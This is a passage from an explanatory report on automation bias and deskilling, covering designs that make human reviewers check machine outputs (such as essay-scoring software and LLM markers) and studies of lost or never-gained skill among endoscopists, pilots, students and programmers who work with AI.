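Green mainly criticises using human review as a reason to trust a system, while this defence mainly supports using it to challenge the system. An agency could accept both arguments by keeping a free and independent appeal but not counting a human signature as evidence of accuracy. It would also have to look for patterns in complaints. Massachusetts found about 1,400 wrong scores because it investigated after one school questioned three. The Post Office, by contrast, often told sub-postmasters who rang about unexplained losses that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

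## Measures against over-reliance and how well they work

A reviewer's signature is poor evidence that anyone has checked a machine's output, so researchers and testing companies have looked for ways to make people check it carefully. Some measures apply before the reviewer sees the output, some apply while she evaluates it, and others change her training or what she is held accountable for. A fair test of a measure counts both how many more of the machine's mistakes people catch and how many more of its correct answers they reject.

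### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Anna's school could make her enter her own mark before the software shows its score. She would then read the essay without seeing the software's 14, and the school would have a record if she later changed her mark from 9 to 13. But she would have to read every essay in full, which would use up most of the time the school hoped to save.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back a machine's advice. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient of a meal to swap for one with fewer carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most,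 and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. If a school let its teachers choose the software they liked best, they might therefore pick the version that protects them least.

Committing to an answer first doesn't eliminate the machine's influence. In the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, an AI's advice swayed people who had just recorded their own assessment. Committing first may also make people too attached to their own answer. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues made an estimate before receiving advice, then gave good advice too little weight.

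The timing of access matters in longer work too. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played members of a town council and received seven documents about the town's contaminated water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether to accept an offer from the company responsible, which wanted the town to drop its lawsuits. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot, supplied with the documents, for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

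| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late, but with 30 minutes the order reversed. The reversal was highly significant (p < 0.001), although no two groups' scores differed significantly at 30 minutes. When the groups are pooled, those who started alone scored about 1.2 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.4. Their advantage is therefore probably real, but this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

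People who started with the chatbot seem to have stopped looking for arguments of their own. When they had 30 minutes instead of 10, they came up with almost no more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given (0.28 more with early access and 0.07 more with continuous access). The extra time added 1.80 such arguments for people with late access and 2.10 for people with no access. Among people given 30 minutes, those with continuous access also remembered significantly fewer documents than those with no access.

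People with late access to the chatbot scored no higher on their essays than people working alone, but their essays were more balanced. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. With 30 minutes, the difference averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without the chatbot, although both groups made about five arguments in total. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

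The researchers found no case in their own testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether starting alone helps people catch errors. It also suggests that deciding first does little to help someone in a hurry. A marker with 54 seconds per essay is closer to the 10-minute group than to the 30-minute one.

### Independent double scoring

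Another option is to hide the software's score from the human marker so that they can't defer to it. In independent double scoring, a person and a computer mark the same essay separately, and a second person reads it if their marks are far apart.

ETS has used two versions of this. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe check scoring, which ETS used for the GRE. The human mark stands unless e-rater's differs from it by too much, in which case a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human marks. The TOEFL, an English test for people applying to universities, used contributory scoring, in which the computer's mark counts towards the result:

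final mark = w × human mark + (1 − w) × computer's mark

Zhang gives one half, one third and two thirds as possible values of w. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 12, the program gives it 14, and the school calls in another reader only when the two scores differ by more than three marks. The student gets 12 under check scoring and 13 under contributory scoring with equal weights. Under either rule, the essay that Anna scored 9 and the software scored 14 would go to another reader.

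Check scoring keeps the computer's mistakes out of the final mark, but it doesn't use the computer's consistency to even out a human marker's day-to-day variation. Contributory scoring uses that consistency but lets the computer's mistakes affect the mark. It resembles a teacher moving partway towards the software's score, except that the testing company chooses in advance how much weight the software's score gets and can change it.

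Under check scoring, a faulty computer mainly raises the cost of scoring. In one phase of *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, the researchers deliberately biased e-rater, as if they had trained it on weaker students. Check scoring then needed between 5% and 8% more adjudications, but the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before, probably because more essays received a second human reading.

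Double scoring by a person and a computer does not catch mistakes that both make. If both give too much credit for length, their marks will agree and nobody will review the essay. Double scoring is more useful when they make different mistakes. For example, ETS found that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human markers did, because the language in such essays is good even when the arguments are weak. A separate human mark would expose some of these cases.

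Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman argued in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017) for replacing the GRE's check scoring with a combined human and machine score. According to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), essays receive an e-rater score as part of their evaluation, which could be true under either method. Since September 2023 each candidate has written one essay instead of two, so an error in marking it now affects the whole writing score.

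The TOEFL has moved further from double scoring. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), an AI engine scores the writing in the version introduced on 21 January 2026, while human ratings train the engine and "provide oversight". Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* reports that, according to ETS, a human won't necessarily review every response. The engine can therefore score an essay wrongly with no human mark to reveal the error. ETS's *Our human-in-the-loop process for scoring* (2024) describes people scoring a set of answers for the AI to learn from, followed by trials and continuing evaluation. These steps can show that the engine works well in general, but they don't check each essay.

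### Confidence displays and explanations

If a reviewer does see the machine's output, a confidence display can help her judge it by showing how likely each output is to be right, so that she can spend longer on the doubtful ones. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to be worse when people lack this case-by-case information. The bias also tends to be worse when the machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis.

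The display helps only if the stated confidence is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten of the marks labelled "90% confident" are right. The off-topic essay Anna is marking resembles, on the surface, many that deserve a 14, so the program might report high confidence in its score. The display would then encourage her to hurry past the essay that most needed her attention.

Explanations often fail to expose a system's bad answers, although a bad reason should make a bad answer easier to spot. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making people's decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.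 Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

A true explanation can still mislead. If the software justified its score of 14 by pointing to clear paragraphs and a varied vocabulary, Anna would find both in the essay and might feel that she had checked the score. An explanation that quoted the sentence that supposedly answers the question would help her more, because she would quickly see that it doesn't. Explanations are probably most useful when checking them is much easier than doing the whole task, which is more often the case in arithmetic than in essay marking.

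Romeo and Conti found more support for measures that get people to verify the output themselves. But their review left out conference papers, which report much of the research on how people use computers, including the experiment by Zhi and colleagues.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues favour two designs meant to make it harder to accept an output without thinking. A reflection machine asks the reviewer questions, such as what else might explain the evidence or which facts about this case are unusual. A defeater gives a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater challenges the basis for the output, for example by warning Anna that the program has processed few essays on this question. A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different answer, such as a note that the essay never mentions the novel it is supposed to discuss.

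They expect rebutting defeaters to work better against automation bias, because these show the reviewer the contrary evidence. That should help more with weak automation bias than with the strong form, which concerns them most.

One objection is that people might defer to the reflection machine instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions rather than supplying facts, so there is less to defer to. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a question can imply an answer. If the software asked Anna whether the essay was off-topic, she would reasonably take this as a hint that it was.

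A rebutting defeater, which is evidence against the program's score, is worth showing to a person only when it is relevant but not decisive. If a program can reliably detect that an essay never mentions the novel, its designers could have it lower the score instead. The evidence is not decisive when, for example, the student may have discussed the novel without naming it. Such warnings will often be false alarms, and reviewers may learn to ignore them. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters could overload people, that compulsory reflection could become another box to tick, and that neither design suits decisions made in seconds.

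Their paper is a philosophical argument and does not test either design experimentally. Buçinca and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since they also made advice harder to accept automatically, but they did so by delaying the advice or having people commit to an answer first, not by using questions or counter-evidence.

### Accountability, training and planted errors

People may check more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to justify their decisions. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance than when they were held accountable only for how well they tracked a target, or not held accountable at all.

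If a school makes Anna explain every mark she changes but none that she accepts, accountability will push her towards accepting the software's marks, as it pushes American doctors towards following NarxCare's recommendations. A better rule would be to ask her to justify a random selection of her marks, whether or not she changed them.

Training can also give people experience of a machine's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with an aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Ordinary practice with a machine that nearly always works teaches people to check less. But people who see a machine make mistakes may also abandon it when it is still better than they are, as they did in the experiments by Dietvorst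 and colleagues. Training should therefore show how often the machine fails and on what kinds of case, not merely that it can fail. Feedback served a similar purpose in Shaw and Nave's third study and, together with payment, made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

A school could plant errors to find out whether Anna was still checking the scores. It would add essays with deliberately wrong scores to the ordinary ones, count how many she corrected, and remove them before any student received a result. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags.

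Planted errors measure vigilance directly, unlike an override rate, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If Anna corrected 12 out of 20, her true rate of correction could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. The errors must also resemble the software's real ones, because she might catch every obviously mistaken zero and still accept a wrong but plausible 14. The school would also need to include some scores it knew to be right, because a teacher who changed every score would catch every planted error.

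### Sending disagreements to a person

Schools have limited staff time for checking marks, so they would like to spend it on the marks most likely to be wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a study by Yeadon and colleagues, tested a low-effort way of finding them. Up to five language models mark each piece of work, and their average becomes the official mark. A person then reviews the pieces on which the models' marks vary most.

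The method depends on disagreement being a sign of error. The researchers compared the spread of the models' marks with the distance between the models' average and the human mark:

| Type of work | Rank correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 0.40 |
| Scientific plots | 0.13 |
| Essays | −0.28 |

Having a person mark the answers with the most disagreement worked very well for the 1,151 school and textbook questions. The 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the marking error, so a person who marked only those could remove more than half of it. The average error on the remaining answers was 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% for the whole set. Sending a random 20% to a person would have removed about 20% of the error.

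These figures come from a simulation that assumes the person always gives the right mark. The study's own human markers differed from their majority verdict by an average of 5.1% of the available marks. If they did no worse on the disputed answers, the error over the whole set would still fall from 12.7% to about 6%. A more serious limitation is that GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, and students may make different kinds of mistakes.

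The method also misses errors that all the models make. On 13 questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human markers had given zero. Typically, the answer looked like competent physics but ended with the wrong number. On nine others, all five gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks, for example because it was rounded differently. Showing the models the official solution reduced the first kind of error from 13 cases to two, but increased the second from nine to 12.

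Models can defer to a bad source, too. When Yeadon and colleagues gave models a deliberately wrong solution, the average error rose to 31.6% of the available marks, and in five cases all the models gave zero to a fully correct answer. Using more models to check the first one offers little protection if they all work from the same faulty answer key.

### Why essays are the hard case

For essays, picking the scripts with the most disagreement was a worse way to find errors than picking scripts at random. With only 55 scripts of five short essays each, the true correlation between disagreement and error could be close to zero, but there is no sign that disagreement helped.

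Part of the problem was the human marks. Five people marked every script, and the average rank correlation between two of them was just 0.054, so they barely agreed on which scripts were better. The reliability of one marker, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.035. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k markers:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five markers (k = 5) and r = 0.035, the reliability of their average mark is about 0.15, so the average was mostly noise. On the same estimate, reaching 0.8 would take about 110 markers. Most of what the study counted as the models' error may therefore have been random variation in human marking, which no warning signal could predict.

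This was an extreme case. The essays were only about 300 words long, and most received similar marks. The judges in Page's study agreed with each other far more. But more reliable human marks would not be enough to make the method work. People agreed well about the scientific plots, yet choosing the most disputed plots was still no better than choosing at random, because the models' remaining errors were small misjudgements of how good a plot was.

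Unlike essays, most of the school questions had a single correct answer. If one model gives an answer full marks and another gives it none, at least one of them is wrong. When two models give an essay 58 and 66, both marks may be defensible, but both may also be far too high, for example if neither model detected that the essay answers the wrong question.

Giving the models examples of marked essays made the problem harder to see, because a teacher reviewing the marks would find very few that looked strange. The average gap between the models' combined mark and the human average fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, less than the typical gap of 6.8 between two people. But the rank correlation was still only 0.03, so the models had learned roughly what marks people give without learning which essays should get them.

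Yeadon and colleagues conclude that for work of this kind, people should either mark everything or moderate the results afterwards. Checking a random sample can show how far a program's marks are from those of careful human markers, but a sample of one essay in five will on average include only a fifth of the errors. Having a person mark every essay independently is more informative than looking for disagreement among models, because models tend to share faults, but it requires someone to read every essay in full.

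### Catching errors without rejecting good advice

A measure that makes reviewers more suspicious can increase the total number of errors. Suppose that Anna's software marks 90 out of 100 essays correctly, and that she corrects two of the ten wrong marks but changes one right mark to a wrong one, leaving nine wrong. After a stern warning about automation bias, she corrects five wrong marks but changes six right ones, leaving 11 wrong. The warning would still look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance, because she corrected more of the software's mistakes.

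Like review itself, a measure against over-reliance reduces errors overall only if the extra wrong outputs people correct outnumber the extra right outputs they spoil. When the machine is right 90% of the time, the share of wrong outputs corrected must rise by more than nine times as much as the share of right outputs spoiled. A hospital might accept a worse ratio to avoid missed diagnoses, but an exam board has less reason to, since a wrongly lowered mark can hurt a student as much as a wrong mark left uncorrected.

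A measure can avoid this trade-off if it makes people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, instead of just more willing to disagree. Feedback and an answer key can do this. A general warning gives Anna no information about the essay in front of her, so it is more likely to change how often she overrules the software than how well she chooses when to.

It also helps to direct suspicion at the outputs most likely to be wrong. Among marks that are right only 60% of the time, suspicion breaks even if it raises the share of wrong marks that are corrected by only one and a half times as much as it raises the share of right marks that are spoiled. When questions have definite answers, disagreement among models can identify these less reliable outputs. A school that marks essays has no equally cheap way to find them, so it must either pay for more independent human readings or let more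 of the software's mistakes through.

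## Loss of skill after work is handed to a machine

Independent human marks are a good check on software only if the markers can still judge writing. If three years of accepting a program's scores have made Anna a worse marker, hiding the score from her will not restore her judgement.

### Lost ability, missing ability and low effort

Someone might perform badly once a machine has gone, even without deskilling or never-skilling, because she still has the ability but isn't using it. In the first week after her school drops the software, Anna might skim essays because she is used to finding a score at the top of the screen. This was only a bad habit if she is reading properly again within a month, but she has lost a skill if she reads every essay with care and still can't tell that one of them answers the wrong question.

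If researchers test people only on the day the machine is removed, they cannot tell a lost skill from low effort, even if they compare the results with those people's earlier scores or with the scores of others who worked without the machine. They also have to test everyone again later, when people have had time to readjust and have some reason to try. A gap that closes within days was probably due to effort or habit, while one that closes only with retraining suggests a lost skill, although people often relearn a rusty skill faster than they first learned it.

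Cognitive offloading damages a skill only if it takes away practice that the skill needs. Someone who adds up a bill on a phone may still be able to do it on paper. Evidence that people think less while using a tool therefore does not show that their ability to think without it has declined.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for detecting growths. From then on, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date of the examination. The researchers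 compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided procedures from the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Deskilling would produce a drop like this, but the study had no comparison centre that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Another expert, Allan Tucker, notes major changes to the endoscopy department during the study. Zhou adds that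 the researchers did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends drawing the camera back out, when most of the inspection happens. Reporting it would have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

A change in the patients' sex ratio cannot explain the fall. Women made up 62% of patients before the AI and 55% afterwards, and doctors in this study were more likely to find adenomas in men, so the later group should have produced more detections. When the researchers adjusted for differences like this, the estimated effect grew slightly, from an odds ratio of about 0.73 (a 27% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma) to 0.69. Unrecorded differences between the groups could still have affected the result.

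The other outcomes are less alarming. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, although the study was too small to rule out a modest change in how many advanced adenomas or cancers they found.

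Even if the AI caused the fall, a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of skill. Three months is very little time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, and they kept practising it, since 648 of the 1,382 later procedures were unaided. A letter to the journal that published the study cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when they had AI, and suggests that they were waiting for the computer's markings instead of searching. Doctors who got used to waiting might also search less thoroughly when the AI was off.

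Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a second letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, such as making sure the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. They regard this as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the machine is absent or wrong. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors improved at anything else, so reallocation is only a possibility. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

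A missed adenoma is as bad for the patient whether the cause is habit or lost skill, but the remedies differ. A reminder or a few days without the AI might correct a habit, while a lost skill would need retraining.

### Three years in Japan

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' detection rate when they worked without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study in 2025, describes three years of follow-up at a single centre, with more than 4,700 colonoscopies matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved and kept the improvement when the AI was off, while the rate of those who started lower did not change.

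Three years is a much better test of lasting loss of skill than three months. However, none of the doctors were classed as beginners, and the research team included developers of the AI. The doctors also performed procedures both with and without the AI throughout, so the study can't show what would happen to someone who always used it.

In February 2026 the journal printed an exchange of letters about the results. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that the doctors had found more of the serious lesions when they worked without AI. They detected invasive cancer in 1.8% of the unaided group and 0.7% of the aided group. Henry and East suggested that the AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

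In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the figures were based on only 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other. The cancers also averaged about two centimetres across, a size that is easy to see with or without AI. The team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed in some way that the matching missed.

Henry and East's objection is about what the AI does while it is on, so it would not be evidence of deskilling even if they were right. The reply is persuasive about the cancers, but it weakens the study's reassuring result. If the matching missed important differences between patients, the patients examined without AI may also have changed over the three years, and a steady detection rate could hide a decline in skill.

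Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors might have been going through a temporary period of adjustment, and the Japanese centre might have managed the AI better. The doctors most at risk may be in neither study. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used this kind of AI. Those early in their careers relied on it more and often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using it. If that pattern is general, studies of veterans will provide little evidence about the doctors who use the AI most and have had the least time to learn without it.

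### What airline pilots kept and lost

Pilots have long worked with automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly.

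Airline pilots still fly regularly, but the computer does much of the work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the guidance systems off.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four pilots failed to carry out a descent they had just read aloud from the chart, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

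The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally signal a faulty instrument. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow down until it triggered the stall warning.

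Bainbridge had expected both physical skill and knowledge to fade in automated plants. On this evidence, knowledge fades faster. The pilots kept their hand-eye skill, but marking an essay requires almost none, so their results are no reason to think Anna would keep her ability to mark.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so the loss of skill is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for navigation, because all 16 pilots had trained extensively in the old method and then stopped using it. It is less safe for instrument faults, because pilots who sometimes practised dealing with them did no better than those who didn't, and perhaps few pilots were ever good at it.

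Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could equally mean that some people are less attentive than others, with or without automation.

### Learning from a machine that gives answers

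Never-skilling is easier to study by experiment, because researchers can teach beginners something new and assign the machine at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest such trial in a school, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam, without books or laptops, on problems much like the practice ones.

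The researchers varied only the help students had during practice. Some classes had their notes and textbook, and others had the chatbot GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Practice with | Change in practice score | Change in exam score |
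|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | about zero |

The percentages are relative to the students with textbooks, who averaged about 32 out of 100 in the exam, so the 17% reduction is a fall of about five marks. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not raise exam scores, so a student's results with an AI can be a very poor guide to what the student has learned.

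GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it each practice problem ten times. Yet students did not do significantly worse on the exam questions that matched the problems where it made more errors of logic. The researchers think the main problem was that students used it as a crutch, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" Students could rely just as heavily on a more accurate model.

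The students who used GPT Base did not notice the harm to their learning, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a board game with AI help did not reliably outperform others once the help was removed, but they rated their own success higher.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, about 15% of the marks available (the paper gives 17%). The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers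 without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
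| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and might have scored well however they had used it.

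The students and programmers in the two trials learned less than they would have done working unaided, but neither trial shows that anybody lost a skill. Both tests came straight after the practice, so they do not show whether the gap lasts. The best evidence on that covers several years but is not from a randomised trial. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions from ten years of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students' odds of answering a supervised question correctly fell by a cumulative 25%. A fall of that size would take a student from an 80% chance of answering correctly (odds of 4 to 1) to a 75% chance (3 to 1).

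The platform cannot detect whether a student has a chatbot open in another window. But according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, by late 2025 high school students were spending 31% less time on each word problem, which they can paste into a chatbot, and about the same time as before on graphing problems, which they would have to redraw by hand. Scores on word problems rose when nobody was supervising. A general decline in mathematics after the pandemic would not produce this combination, so chatbots are by far the most likely cause. However, the 2025 students were a different group from those in 2022, so this is a sign of never-skilling across a population rather than of individuals getting worse.

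### Giving up sooner

Some of the harm may come from reduced effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. Participants assigned to the AI group had a GPT-5 assistant for the first part of the session. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

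| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed many weak participants from the control group but few from the AI group, where the assistant could solve the problems for them. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pretest taken without the assistant. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

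Extra skipping can explain at most about half the gap in each experiment, even if the AI group would have solved every additional problem it skipped. People who attempted a problem may also have tried less hard than usual. But effort is probably not the whole explanation, since the Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades and those with GPT Base still did worse. The control groups had also just had more practice, having worked through a dozen fraction problems by hand while many of the AI users were copying answers.

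In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said that they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. The people who asked for hints may have done better because they were unusually able or determined to begin with, not because hints protected their skill. Participants who had the assistant and never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, which had no assistant. Ignoring an assistant cannot improve anyone's fractions, so these participants must have been unusually able or determined. The pretest found no significant differences among the groups, but it consisted of only three easy problems.

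Participants in online experiments may also cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI after being told not to. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help. If more people in the control groups than in the AI groups used it anyway, because they hadn't been given an assistant, the true effect is smaller than the one shown in the table.

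Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and they acknowledge that the effect might disappear within hours. They also suggest that it might build up, because someone used to getting an answer in seconds may find ordinary work slow by comparison and turn to the AI sooner the next time. A 15-minute session is too short to test this, so researchers would need to have the same people use an AI for months and work without it at intervals.

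### Brain activity and surveys

Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) attracted the most public attention, but it is much weaker evidence. Its 54 participants, in three groups of 18, wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. They wrote in three sessions over several months while EEG recorded the electrical activity of their brains. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions, and the former ChatGPT users still seemed less engaged when they wrote without a tool. Kosmyna and colleagues called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

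Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also found that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* contradicts itself on a central point. Its results section says that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in the fourth session than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but its discussion says the reverse.

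The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the results could appear without any loss of skill. Lower brain activity is expected when someone offloads part of a task. People would also struggle to quote sentences that ChatGPT wrote, and feel less ownership of them, even if they had not become worse writers. Only the fourth session tested people after the tool was taken away. It had no group that kept using the same tool on a familiar topic, so practice could have produced some of the differences.

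Surveys have the opposite problem, with large samples but no way to establish cause. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a study of 666 people by Gerlich, in which those who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites another, of 299 science and engineering students, in which those who routinely relied on AI reported less reflection. AI may have weakened these people's thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also be keener to use AI, and a heavy workload could make people both use AI more and reflect less. Gerlich attributes the link to cognitive offloading, but answers collected at one time cannot show whether the AI use or the weaker thinking came first.

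In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because slower solvers were more likely to want help.

### When AI helps people learn

AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. ChatGPT's hints did at least as well as hints written by human tutors.

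The result of the hints trial looks better than that of GPT Tutor, which also gave hints but produced no gain in the Turkish exam. The comparison groups may explain the difference, since an AI tutor can be much better than no help without being better than a decent lesson. The Turkish control students had a teacher's review, a textbook and their notes, while the control group in the hints trial had no help.

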